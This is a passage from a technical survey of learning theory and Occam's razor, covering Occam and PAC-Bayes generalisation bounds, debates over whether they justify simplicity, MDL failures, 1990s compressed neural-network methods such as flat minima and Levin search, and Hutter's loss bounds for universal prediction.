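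The proof is a counting argument. A hypothesis with an error above 5% has a chance of less than 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³, of labelling 1,000 random examples correctly. At most 2⁵⁰ hypotheses, about 10¹⁵, have a code of 50 bits or fewer. The chance that any of the bad ones among them fits all the examples is therefore less than one in ten million, so a learner that finds a consistent 50-bit hypothesis can be confident that its error is at most 5%. But there may be 10³⁰ hypotheses of up to 100 bits, and 1,000 examples are too few to give the same guarantee for them.

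*Sharpening Occam's Razor* (2003), by Ming Li, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi, gives the number of examples that suffices in general:

m = max { (2/ε) ln(1/δ), ((2 ln 2) · s^β / ε)^(1/(1−α)) }.

Let s^β be 100 bits, and let ε and δ both be 0.05. If α is 0, so that the hypothesis does not grow with the data, 2,773 examples are enough. If α is ½, which means weaker compression, the formula gives 7.7 million.

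Kearns and Vazirani use the theorem to analyse a simple learner. Suppose a diagnosis depends on 20 symptoms, each present or absent, and the true rule is a conjunction such as "fever and no rash". The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions and crosses out any condition that a patient with the disease fails to meet. The conjunction of the remaining conditions always fits the data. Each symptom can appear in a conjunction as present, as absent or not at all, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. By the counting argument, 500 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, even though over a million combinations of symptoms are possible.

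### Deriving the description-length bound

The 1987 theorem requires noiseless labels and a perfect fit. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives a more general bound that drops both requirements and gives each hypothesis a guarantee that depends on its length.

If a hypothesis h is fixed before the data arrive, its errors on m i.i.d. examples are independent, and each occurs with probability equal to h's true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this true error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²).

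A learner chooses its hypothesis *after* seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all hypotheses at once. Write the hypotheses in a prefix code fixed before the data, let L(h) be the length of h, and allow h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(h)). By Kraft's inequality, these allowances add up to at most δ, and the chance that at least one guarantee fails is no larger than their sum. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ · 2^(−L(h)) and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

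error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( (L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the generalisation gap is at most 0.19 for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits and about 0.06 for one of 100 bits. At roughly 29,000 bits, the permitted gap reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing. Listing the weights of a neural network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits, so this bound is useless for that network unless someone finds a much shorter description.

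The bound holds whether or not the code reflects any real belief about which hypotheses are likely. With an absurd code, though, a hypothesis with a short codeword is unlikely to fit the data well. Unlike Solomonoff's theorem, the bound requires the examples to be i.i.d.

Langford illustrates how error bounds loosen when the same data are used to choose a hypothesis and to judge it. In one example, the rule "it never rains" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If these days are fresh test data, the rule's true error lies between 30% and 47%, with 90% confidence. If they are training data, and the rule had a prior weight of 0.1, the interval widens to between 26% and 51%. Langford also proves that, for any prior and sample size, there is a learning problem in which the true error is about as large as the bound permits, with probability close to δ. Nobody can therefore improve the bound much without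 extra information about the problem.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Many hypotheses have real-valued parameters, and a number with infinitely many digits has no finite code in general. David McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem, published in 1999, gets round this by moving from single hypotheses to distributions over them. The learner starts with a prior P, fixed before the data, and ends with a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. It labels each new case with a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. In the version that Langford proves, the following holds for all Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

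KL(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((m+1)/δ) ) / m.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in natural logarithms. On the left side, it is the divergence between two coin flips whose biases are the two error rates. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap between the error rates is at most √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((m+1)/δ)) / 2m), which has nearly the same form as the description-length bound.

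The term KL(Q‖P) depends only on how far the learner narrows the choice of hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and 256 of them fit the data equally well. If the learner picks one of the 256, KL(Q‖P) is 10 bits. If it spreads Q evenly over all 256, KL(Q‖P) is only 2 bits, because the learner has narrowed the choice by only a factor of four. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, KL(Q‖P) is L(h) · ln 2 again, and the extra ln(m+1) term raises the gap for the 100-bit hypothesis only from 0.060 to 0.064. The theorem bounds the average error of hypotheses drawn from Q, so any particular one may do worse. Researchers later computed bounds of this kind for real neural networks.

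### Simplicity or the size of the class

Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the PAC theorem comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, insofar as the razor means a preference for shorter hypotheses. Critics object that the proof uses length only to count hypotheses. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, before the theorem existed, in an analysis that Blumer and colleagues later built on. He wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility." Pedro Domingos raised a similar objection in 1999.

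The example of the symptom-rule learner supports the critics. The learner removes a condition only when the data require it, so it returns the *longest* conjunction that fits the data. Its guarantee would be the same if it returned the shortest, because both conjunctions come from the same set of 3²⁰ hypotheses.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a more extreme case in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules in order and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules. Nearly all of them are enormously long, since the number already has over 2,000 digits when m = 5. Yet if one of them fits all 1,000 examples, the counting argument gives it a better guarantee than a 50-bit rule, because there are only 168 candidates. Each of these rules does have a short description,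 such as "the rule with number m^(m^m) for m = 7", but the guarantee does not depend on that formula. Any small set fixed in advance gives its members short codes, and Shalizi adds that an equally sparse random selection of rules works too.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a formal version of the objection. An "Anti-Occam" learner searches only the *most* complex hypotheses, as many of them as an Occam learner would search among the simplest. It has the same guarantee as the Occam learner, provided that it always finds a hypothesis close to the target. The reasoning that is supposed to support Occam's razor would therefore also support a preference for complexity. Herrmann concludes that the guarantee comes from restricting the search to a small enough set, together with an unstated "similarity property" that ensures the set contains a good approximation to the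 target.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the two learners are not on a par. The same function can be described in infinitely many ways, so there may be no most complex description to start from. An Occam learner also does not need the similarity property, because its length limit is never below the target's length and its search set therefore always includes the target. A learner that searches some other set of the same size cannot be sure of including the target unless it already knows something about it. One could try to include the target by searching all functions above a certain length, but with 20 symptoms this leaves nearly 2^1,048,576 functions, and the theorem would then require more examples than there are possible combinations of symptoms.

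Shalizi answers that Anti-Occam learners seem well defined once one chooses a way of writing hypotheses down, and that Occam learners depend on such a choice too. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this dependence and agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not show that simple hypotheses are more credible. In their view, simplicity is a practical way to organise a search, by starting from the shortest hypotheses and raising the length limit until one fits. Any other ordering with a definite starting point could in principle work.

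In 1990, Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a converse theorem. For many classes of rules, an Occam algorithm exists whenever the class is efficiently PAC learnable. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) removes a technical limitation from their result. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that the theorem shows an Occam algorithm exists for these classes, but not that it learns better than other algorithms.

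The critics seem right about what the theorem proves, but one point in the reply still holds. Only a few hypotheses can have short codes, so a learner must favour a few, whichever they are, and penalise nearly all the others to have guarantees over an infinite class.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a version of the razor that applies to classes of hypotheses. It measures the complexity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because with a suitable α they can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. Training error is guaranteed to track true error, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension of the class is finite.

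This also works for a sequence of ever richer classes. If class n has weight w(n), and the weights add up to at most 1, the permitted gap for its members is, up to a constant factor,

√( (VC dimension of class n − log w(n) − log δ) / m ).

Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants such a guarantee must trade fit against the complexity of the class, whether or not the world is simple. This justification does not extend to single hypotheses. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026), Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn later used this distinction to argue that simplicity-based accounts of neural networks leave an "explanatory gap".

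### When every model is wrong

The description-length bound limits the error of whatever hypothesis a learner picks. MDL minimises the total message length rather than this bound, and the hypothesis with the shortest message may not have the lowest bound. Peter Grünwald and John Langford showed in 2007 that if no model in the class is true, MDL can then keep choosing a worse hypothesis than the best one available, however much data it has.

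A simplified version of their construction has 1,000 cases, of which 600 are hard. Every rule labels the easy cases correctly. Rule A is wrong on a third of the hard ones, so its error is 20%. The other rules, of which there are infinitely many, do no better than a coin flip on the hard cases, so their error is 30%. To encode the labels with a rule's help, MDL lists the cases that the rule got wrong. This code treats errors as equally likely on every case, but here they occur only on the hard ones.

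Listing rule A's 200 errors takes about 727 bits. Among the first 2⁶⁰⁰ of the other rules, about one will label all 600 hard cases correctly by luck. Naming that rule takes about 620 bits, and stating that it made no errors takes another 10. MDL therefore selects the lucky rule, although it mislabels 30% of new cases. More data do not help, because both lengths grow in proportion to the number of cases. Grünwald and Langford proved a similar result for Bayesian classifiers.

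The error bound still holds, since under it the lucky rule's error could be as high as 47%. If rule A has a one-bit code, its bound is only about 24%, so a learner that minimised the bound would correctly choose rule A. The failure comes from weighing a bit of model against a bit of data when the data code rests on a false assumption about the errors.

### When the compressor is imperfect

Even if the true source is in the class, nobody can usually find the shortest description of the data. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, worked out how much imperfection MDL can tolerate. Their learner predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step it selects a model that nearly minimises

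λ · L(model) + L(data | model),

and predicts with that model alone. The number λ sets how heavily model length counts, and ordinary MDL has λ = 1.

If the selected model is always within a fixed number of bits C of the minimum, and λ is at least 1, the total expected squared error over all time is finite. The bound on this error grows in proportion to 2^(L(μ)), where μ is the true source, whereas the bound for Solomonoff's weighted average grows only in proportion to K(μ). For a source with a 20-bit description, the bound is about 14 for the average and about 350 million for MDL with exact minimisation. With λ = 1, each one-bit increase in C doubles the MDL bound. Li and colleagues also prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, so relying on one model instead of averaging over many can lead to a much larger total error.

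If λ is below 1, the guarantee fails because the penalty for memorising the data is too small. With 1,000 random bits and λ = 0.9, for example, the fair-coin model needs about 1,000 bits for the data, but a model that lists the data has a weighted length of only a little over 900.

The guarantee also fails, for every λ, if the slack is a percentage instead of a fixed number of bits. Suppose a fair coin produces the data and the compressor only has to come within 1% of the shortest description. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.55 needs about 1.007 bits per flip, so on a long sequence it stays within the tolerance. A learner that keeps this model is wrong by 0.05 at every step, however much data it sees. The theorem is about the worst choice the tolerance permits, so a real compressor that comes within 1% may still choose the fair coin.

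## Schmidhuber and others on compressed neural networks and codes, 1991 to 1999

The description-length bound is useful for a large neural network only if it has a description much shorter than a full list of its weights. In the 1990s several researchers looked for ways to train such networks, among them Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Jürgen Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter in Munich. Some of their methods shorten the description of the weights, and others simplify a network's internal code for its input.

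All but one of these methods use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation computes that direction by working backwards from the network's output.

### Passing on only the surprises

Schmidhuber's history compression is a method for learning from sequences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps an internal state, so earlier symbols can affect later outputs. For the network to learn that an early symbol matters, backpropagation has to carry the error back through every step in between. The longer the gap, the less information the error signal carries.

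Schmidhuber (1991), in *Adaptive History Compression for Learning to Divide and Conquer*, shortened the gap between related inputs by leaving out the steps that a network can already predict. The first network learns to predict its next input and passes only the inputs it gets wrong, with the times they occurred, to a second network. The second network learns to predict its own next input. When it stops improving, one can add a third network that receives only the inputs the second gets wrong.

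Passing the surprises up to the higher level loses no information, because anyone who has the low-level network, the first input and the list of surprises can reconstruct the sequence. They run the network again, accept its prediction wherever there was no surprise, and correct it wherever there was one. The list must include the time of each surprise. For example, if a network always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequences aabb and abbb produce the same surprises, a and b, and differ only in the time of the b (step 3 or step 2).

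Hochreiter tested the method on a stream of two sequences in random order: the symbol a followed by b₁ to b₂₀, and x followed by the same twenty symbols. Besides predicting each symbol, the system had to output 1 at the end of a sequence that began with a, and 0 at the end of one that began with x. The low-level network soon learned to predict b₁ to b₂₀, so the second network received only the a's and x's and the final outputs that the first one got wrong, which shortened the gap from 20 steps to one. Storing a sequence of 21 symbols from an alphabet of 22 in full takes about 94 bits, but if a network can predict everything after the first symbol, only one bit has to be stored.

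This test used a version with only two networks, the "automatizer" below and the "chunker" above. The automatizer must also predict the chunker's internal state. To do so, it must remember whether the sequence began with a or x, which also lets it predict the final output. The chunker then receives less and less input, and ideally becomes unnecessary.

The system learned the 20-step task from fewer than 5,000 sequences in 13 of 17 runs, and from at most 35,000 in the other four. An ordinary recurrent network had not learned it after a million sequences, when Hochreiter stopped the runs. A million may have been too few, since the ordinary network needed between 250,000 and 3.5 million sequences on an easier version with a five-step gap. Still, in most runs the system needed at least 200 times fewer sequences than the ordinary network. The open-source project cybertronai, which re-implements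 early experiments, solved the 20-step task with all ten random seeds it tried, using a modern optimiser.

Schmidhuber, in *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, also reports a harder test with a hierarchy of several levels. The system had to tell apart strings of a's and b's that had long endings in common. The hierarchy learned this within a few hundred thousand strings, and the ordinary network failed completely. The same paper describes a refinement in which an input affects the upper network more strongly the higher its log loss, so that a slightly unexpected input counts for a little and a very unexpected one for a lot. (Schmidhuber later based a theory of curiosity on how fast a learner's compression improves.)

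History compression simplifies the code that the upper network receives but doesn't limit the weights of either network. The argument that no information is lost applies to the hierarchy, where each level stops learning before the next one starts. The two-network version has no proof of stability, because the automatizer may unlearn old predictions while it learns to predict the chunker. The 20-step test shows that short codes can make learning much faster, but it can't show that they generalise better, because there were only two sequences and the networks saw both in training.

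### Codes whose parts do not predict one another

A code can also be redundant at a single moment, if some of its units can be predicted from the others. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) set out to remove this redundancy by learning a factorial code, whose units are statistically independent. The probability of an input is then the product of the probabilities of its code symbols.

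One of Schmidhuber's examples has four inputs with unequal probabilities and two code units that are either on (1) or off (0):

| Input | Probability | Code F | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/9 | 11 | 01 |
| b | 2/9 | 01 | 00 |
| c | 2/9 | 10 | 10 |
| d | 4/9 | 00 | 11 |

Both codes give every input its own codeword. Under code F, each unit is on a third of the time, whatever the other one does, so 11 occurs with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, the same as input a. Under code B, the first unit is on four times out of five when the second is on, but only half the time when the second is off. Storing the two units separately takes an average of 1.84 bits per input with code F and 1.91 with code B. No code that keeps the four inputs apart can take fewer than 1.84 bits, so in this example making the units independent is the same as compressing the code as far as possible.

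The training algorithm gives each unit i a predictor, a small network that sees all the *other* units and estimates unit i's value. If yᵢ is the unit's value and Pᵢ the estimate, both depend on the input, and the objective is

V = ½ Σ (Pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

summed over all units and all inputs. The predictors follow the gradient of V downwards, and the code units follow it upwards. A unit that never changes contributes nothing to V, because its predictor is always right, and the same is true of a unit that copies another. To contribute, a unit has to vary in a way that the rest of the code does not reveal. With ideal predictors, V is 2 for code F and 1.9 for code B. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Unsupervised Minimax*, compares this contest with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell them from real data.

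Schmidhuber conjectured that V always reaches its maximum at a factorial code if a suitable one exists, but could justify this only for special cases. The small difference between 2 and 1.9 suggests that gradient ascent may get stuck at a nearly independent code. In the example, gradient ascent found a factorial code in seven of ten runs, and in the other three the code no longer distinguished all four inputs.

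Results on larger problems depended on how the inputs were presented. With 16 equally likely inputs, each with its own input line, one run in ten found a factorial code. When the 16 inputs were encoded as four-bit numbers, a variant that updated the weights after every input succeeded in nine runs out of ten. But equally likely four-bit numbers are already a factorial code, so the network could succeed by copying them. It could also have copied its inputs in the seven successful runs of the four-input example, where the success rate fell below half when each input had its own line.

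Schmidhuber also gave the system more units than it needed. With four units for four equally likely inputs, the variant left two units constant in all ten runs, and the original algorithm did so in five of ten. Schmidhuber saw this as an instance of Occam's razor, with simplicity measured by the number of units in use, and expected such codes to have the potential to generalise better. The experiments did not test this, because the training data included every possible input.

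### Weights with noise

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied MDL to the weights themselves in 1993. Imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights of a network, and then the network's error on each case, so that the receiver can correct the network's outputs. If Gaussian distributions of fixed width define the codes for both, the total length is, apart from constants,

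Σ (error)² / 2σ² + Σ (weight)² / 2σ_w²,

where σ and σ_w are the two widths. This is the objective of weight decay, an older method that penalises large weights. Hinton and van Camp therefore saw weight decay as a crude form of MDL, with a wasteful code. It sends every weight to the same number of digits, although the network's predictions may hardly depend on some of them.

Their own method replaces each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q, whose mean and noise level the network learns. The more noise a weight can tolerate, the fewer bits it takes to send. The number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) of Q from a Gaussian prior P that the sender and receiver have agreed on.

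A noisy weight takes fewer bits to send, on net, than an exact one. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives a weight a mean of 0.5 and noise with standard deviation 0.1. The sender uses random bits to draw a value from this distribution, and sends it to three decimal places, which takes about 11.5 bits on average. Once the receiver has all the correct outputs, it can run the same learning algorithm, obtain the same distribution Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. These bits, about 8.7 of them, could have carried another message, so subtracting them leaves a net total of 2.8 bits. With noise of 0.5 the net total would be only 0.6 bits, and it would be zero for a weight whose distribution equals the prior. But more noise also makes the predictions worse, so the errors take more bits to send, and training balances the bits for the weights against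 the bits for the errors.

Honkela and Valpola's *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004) traces this refund argument to Wallace, who published it in 1990. It also shows that Bayesian statisticians minimise the same total length when they approximate a posterior distribution. Hinton and van Camp could compute this length exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In 2011, Alex Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* extended the approach to most kinds of network.

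McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem, which came six years after Hinton and van Camp's paper, also uses KL(Q‖P) to bound the generalisation gap. The theorem does not quite cover their method, because it requires a prior fixed in advance. They fitted their prior, a mixture of five Gaussians, to the weights during training and did not count the bits needed to send it.

The experiment had few data and many weights. The task was to predict the effectiveness of peptides (short chains of amino acids) from 128 measurements each, with 105 training cases and 420 test cases. The network had 521 weights. An error of 1 in this table is what one gets by always guessing the average:

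| Method | Error on test cases |
|---|---|
| Network without penalty | 0.967 |
| Network with weight decay | 0.317 |
| Network with noisy weights | 0.286 |
| Linear regression without penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, penalty tuned on the test cases | 0.291 |

Limiting the weights clearly helped, but the method of limiting them mattered less. Even a linear model came close, although it had the unfair advantage of being tuned on the test cases. The result for noisy weights comes from the best of five runs, chosen by total description length.

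Another result counts against the MDL principle, at least with this code. The network with the shortest description was useless. All its weights except the output bias had the same negative value, and its error was about 1. Since the prior adapts to the weights, identical weights take almost no bits to send. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing weights. To avoid this network, they counted only 5% of the weights' description length at first and gradually raised the share to 100%, so that training settled at a useful network with a longer description. The experiment therefore supports penalising the information in the weights, but not choosing the shortest description.

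### Programs that write the weights

Hinton and van Camp's method encodes each weight separately, so it cannot shorten the description of weights that follow a rule, such as 1, 2, 3, …, 100. A program can use the rule to generate them, and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, searched for short programs that print a network's weights.

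Some of the candidate programs never stop running. Levin had proposed a search in 1973 that gets round this with time limits. It proceeds in phases, and in phase i it runs every program p for at most

2^(i − length(p))

steps. Each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets. The search therefore tends to find the program with the smallest sum of length and logarithm of running time, a trade-off that Schmidhuber later built into a prior, the speed prior.

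Schmidhuber tested the idea on a single unit with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In one task the correct output was the number of ones, so every weight should be 1. In the other it was the sum of the *positions* of the ones, so the weights should be 1, 2, 3 and so on (or 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting from zero). Each task had three training examples.

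Three examples are far too few to determine 100 weights. Suppose a random half of the inputs are on in each example of the counting task. Starting from zero, gradient descent then fits all three examples by giving each input a weight of roughly 0, ½, 1 or 1½, depending on how many of the examples had that input on. On a new case with 50 ones, the network typically outputs about 37 instead of 50.

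Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated the search with Schmidhuber's language of 13 instructions and found the same solutions, which are correct on every possible input. For the counting task, one solution is the four numbers 1, 0, 2, 0. The first pair means "output the content of address 0" and the second means "jump to address 0". Address 0 contains 1, the code for the output instruction, so the program writes ones until all 100 weights are set. The eight-number program for positions reserves a memory cell, then repeatedly adds one to the cell and outputs the result.

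The search ran 74 programs for the counting task and 34,341 for the positions. Piepenbrock and Brugman reduced the computation by allowing 10 memory cells, where Schmidhuber had allowed 1,000. cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs* gives a range of 100,000 to a million programs for the original search on the counting task. In cybertronai's version, the program counts the ones directly instead of writing weights. That search tried 770,603 programs in about a second, and the five-instruction program it found was right on all 200 test inputs.

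The search generalised perfectly from three examples, but the Occam theorem of 1987 hardly explains this. With 74 candidates and three random examples, the counting argument guarantees only that the error is at most 91%, with 95% confidence. The search did much better because the answers are numbers between 0 and 100, so a wrong program rarely gets all three right, and because Schmidhuber chose tasks whose solutions are very short in this language. If the right weights had been 100 arbitrary numbers, the shortest program would have had to list them. Even a 50-bit solution can require searching about 10¹⁵ candidates.

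The choice of programming language noticeably affects such small problems. When Piepenbrock and Brugman replaced the output instruction with one that also has to name the weight it writes to, the solution for positions grew from eight numbers to nine, and the search grew from 34,341 programs to 227,417. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later described the weights with a list of frequencies instead of a program. A few frequencies can describe weights that vary smoothly across a network, so regular networks again have short descriptions.

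### Weights that need few digits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found a method that shortens the weights' description and works with gradient descent. They presented it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and gave the full account in *Flat Minima* (1997). Training ends at a minimum of the error, a setting of the weights that small changes cannot improve. A minimum is flat if the error stays nearly the same over a large region around it, and sharp if the error rises steeply.

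Rounding the weights in a flat region does no harm, so they need few digits. Suppose that all weights lie between −1 and 1. If a weight can vary by 0.1 in either direction, recording which of 10 intervals it lies in is enough, and this takes 3.3 bits. If it can vary by only 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals, and recording the right one takes 10 bits. A network with 500 weights therefore needs about 1,660 bits at the flat minimum and 4,980 at the sharp one. With 10,000 training examples, the description-length bound limits the generalisation gap of the rounded network to 0.24 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

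The training objective adds a penalty for weight precision to the usual error. The larger the box around the current weights in which the network's outputs hardly change, the smaller the penalty. The penalty therefore depends on how sensitive each output is to each weight. Its gradient involves second derivatives, but computing it takes only a constant factor longer than ordinary backpropagation. Unlike Hinton and van Camp's method, this one needs no Gaussian assumptions or well-chosen prior for the weights.

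The theoretical argument in *Flat Minima* concerns a learner that draws its weights at random from a distribution that favours a good fit. The paper splits this learner's expected error into underfitting and overfitting parts, and argues that a flat minimum makes the overfitting part small. Because the argument concerns expected error and rests on certain assumptions, it does not guarantee that a particular flat network will do well.

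The evidence for flat minimum search came from small networks. In a test on stock-market prediction, it did better than plain backpropagation, weight decay and "optimal brain surgeon", which deletes unneeded weights. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts that it also gave the smallest generalisation gap on two-class problems.

### Simple weights that produce simple codes

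In 1999 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used flat minimum search to learn codes with an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. They called the method LOCOCODE, for low-complexity coding and decoding. Its objective is the reconstruction error plus the penalty for precise weights, and has no term for the code. Predictability minimisation acts on the code directly, as does the later information bottleneck method, which limits how much a code retains about the input.

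The codes tend to be sparse, meaning that only a few units are active for any input. When a code unit is off, the weights that lead from it to the output don't affect the reconstruction, so they can take any value and don't have to be specified. A network whose code units are mostly off can therefore be described with few digits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's analysis suggests that the code will consist of a few simple, independent features if the inputs result from a few simple causes. They considered this common in visual data.

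Their main test used noisy images of horizontal and vertical bars on a small grid. The ideal code has one unit for each bar. LOCOCODE found such codes even for versions in which the bars do not simply add up where they cross. Two standard methods for extracting features, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, did not. LOCOCODE's codes also worked well as input to a system that classified spoken vowels.

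LOCOCODE comes closer than the decade's other methods to connecting a simple function with a simple code. The connection depends on assuming that the data have simple causes, which is true of the bar images by construction. The vowel results are better evidence that such codes are useful, but they come from a single benchmark.

### Making a flat minimum sharp

Researchers took a new interest in flat minima when they found that flatness also tends to go with good generalisation in much larger networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), by Laurent Dinh and colleagues, then showed that the usual measures of flatness can change arbitrarily while the network's function stays the same.

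Their argument uses a property of the most common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. So multiplying all the weights into a layer of these units by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 produces a network that gives the same output for every input.

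A network with two weights can have minima that compute the same function but differ in sharpness. Suppose the output is w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), and the only training example requires an output of 1 for x = 1. The squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)² when w₁ is positive, so w₁ = w₂ = 1 is a minimum. The curvature in the direction of w₂, a common measure of sharpness, is 2w₁², which equals 2. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the curvature is 200. Multiplying w₁ and dividing w₂ by a larger factor can make the curvature arbitrarily large.

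The size of the flat region is no better as a measure. In the example, the error is tiny everywhere along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the strip around this curve has infinite area, so every minimum on it belongs to the same infinite region. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes are finite, but rescaling the weights can change their size. If a layer has 100 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, doubling the incoming weights doubles their tolerances, and halving the outgoing weights halves theirs. With a fixed range for the weights, this shortens the description by 90 bits without changing the function.

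More generally, Dinh and colleagues point out that one can describe the same set of functions with parameters other than the weights. A suitable choice of parameters makes sharp minima flat and flat minima sharp, but it can't affect how well a function generalises.

One answer, proposed in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is a measure of flatness that stays the same when the layers are rescaled. In the two-weight example, multiplying the curvature by the square of the weight has this effect. For w₂, the result is 1² × 2 = 2 before the rescaling and 0.1² × 200 = 2 after it. This amounts to measuring a weight's tolerance as a percentage of its size.

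The description-length bound suggests another answer. It guarantees a small gap between training and test error for a function if at least one setting of the weights that computes the function has a short description. The sharp copy has a longer description than the flat original, but it makes the same predictions, so the same guarantee applies. The example of Dinh and colleagues therefore refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly, but not the claim that networks with short descriptions generalise well. Changing the parameterisation changes the code, so one may not choose a parameterisation after training to make the network look flat.

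A drawback of this defence is that it makes flatness depend on a choice of language, like every other measure of simplicity. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, likewise concludes that different definitions of flatness can give very different results. Most experiments measure the sharpness of a trained network in its ordinary weights, which reveals little about the function unless the training method happens to avoid needlessly sharp copies of it.

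Sharpness can also have a harmless cause that rescaling cannot remove. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, networks trained on artificial tasks generalised perfectly at both sharp and flat minima, and the difference in sharpness reflected the shape of the boundary between the classes. If the true boundary is intricate, the right weights may have to be specified to many digits, and a flatter network would draw the boundary in the wrong place.

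## Hutter's optimality results and the choice of reference machine, 2000 to 2026

From about 2000, Marcus Hutter tried to show that the universal prior is, in several senses, the best one a predictor can use, even though every measure of simplicity depends on a choice of language. The meaning of "best" depends on which alternatives the prior is compared with, and these differ from theorem to theorem.

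### From probabilities to decisions

Solomonoff's theorem limits how far M's probabilities stray from the true ones, but people usually need probabilities in order to decide something. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses, with these losses:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
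|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p for the umbrella and p for the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 12.5%. Hutter's universal learner calculates expected losses using M's probabilities in place of the true ones, and takes the action with the smallest. The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, but the action must not affect what happens next.

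Let L_μ be the total expected loss of someone who knows the true source μ, and L_M that of the universal learner. Then

L_M − L_μ ≤ D + √(4 · L_μ · D + D²), with D ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

D is the total expected divergence between μ's predictions and M's, and it is finite because M dominates μ. Hutter gives the proof in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. He writes in the acknowledgements of an earlier paper, *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, that Solomonoff encouraged him to look for such bounds.

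For a source with a 100-bit program, D is at most 69.3. When the informed person has lost 10,000, the learner has lost at most about 1,740 more, or 17%. At 1,000,000, the excess is at most about 16,700, or 1.7%. The excess can keep growing, but only with the square root of the informed person's unavoidable loss.

The excess loss from acting on M's predictions can grow even though M's regret in log loss never exceeds a constant. A small error of size ε in a probability can change a close decision and add about ε to the loss, while adding only about ε² to the divergence. A fixed total divergence D therefore allows n such errors with nε² = D, and together they add nε = √(nD) to the loss.

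Hutter proves that this cannot be improved in general. Suppose there are 100 coins, each of which lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. Nobody knows which sides are favoured, and the result of one coin gives no information about the others. Someone who knew the favoured sides would make 40 errors on average in predicting the tosses. A learner that gives all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities equal weight puts the chance of heads at one half for every coin, and in the worst case it always picks the unfavoured side and makes 60 errors on average. The total squared error here is 2, and it can replace D in the bound when the loss is a count of errors. The bound on the excess is then 2 + √(4 · 40 · 2 + 2²) = 20, which equals the learner's actual excess. No other method does much better in the worst case, because every method makes 50 errors on average over all the possibilities, and so at least 50 on one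 of them.

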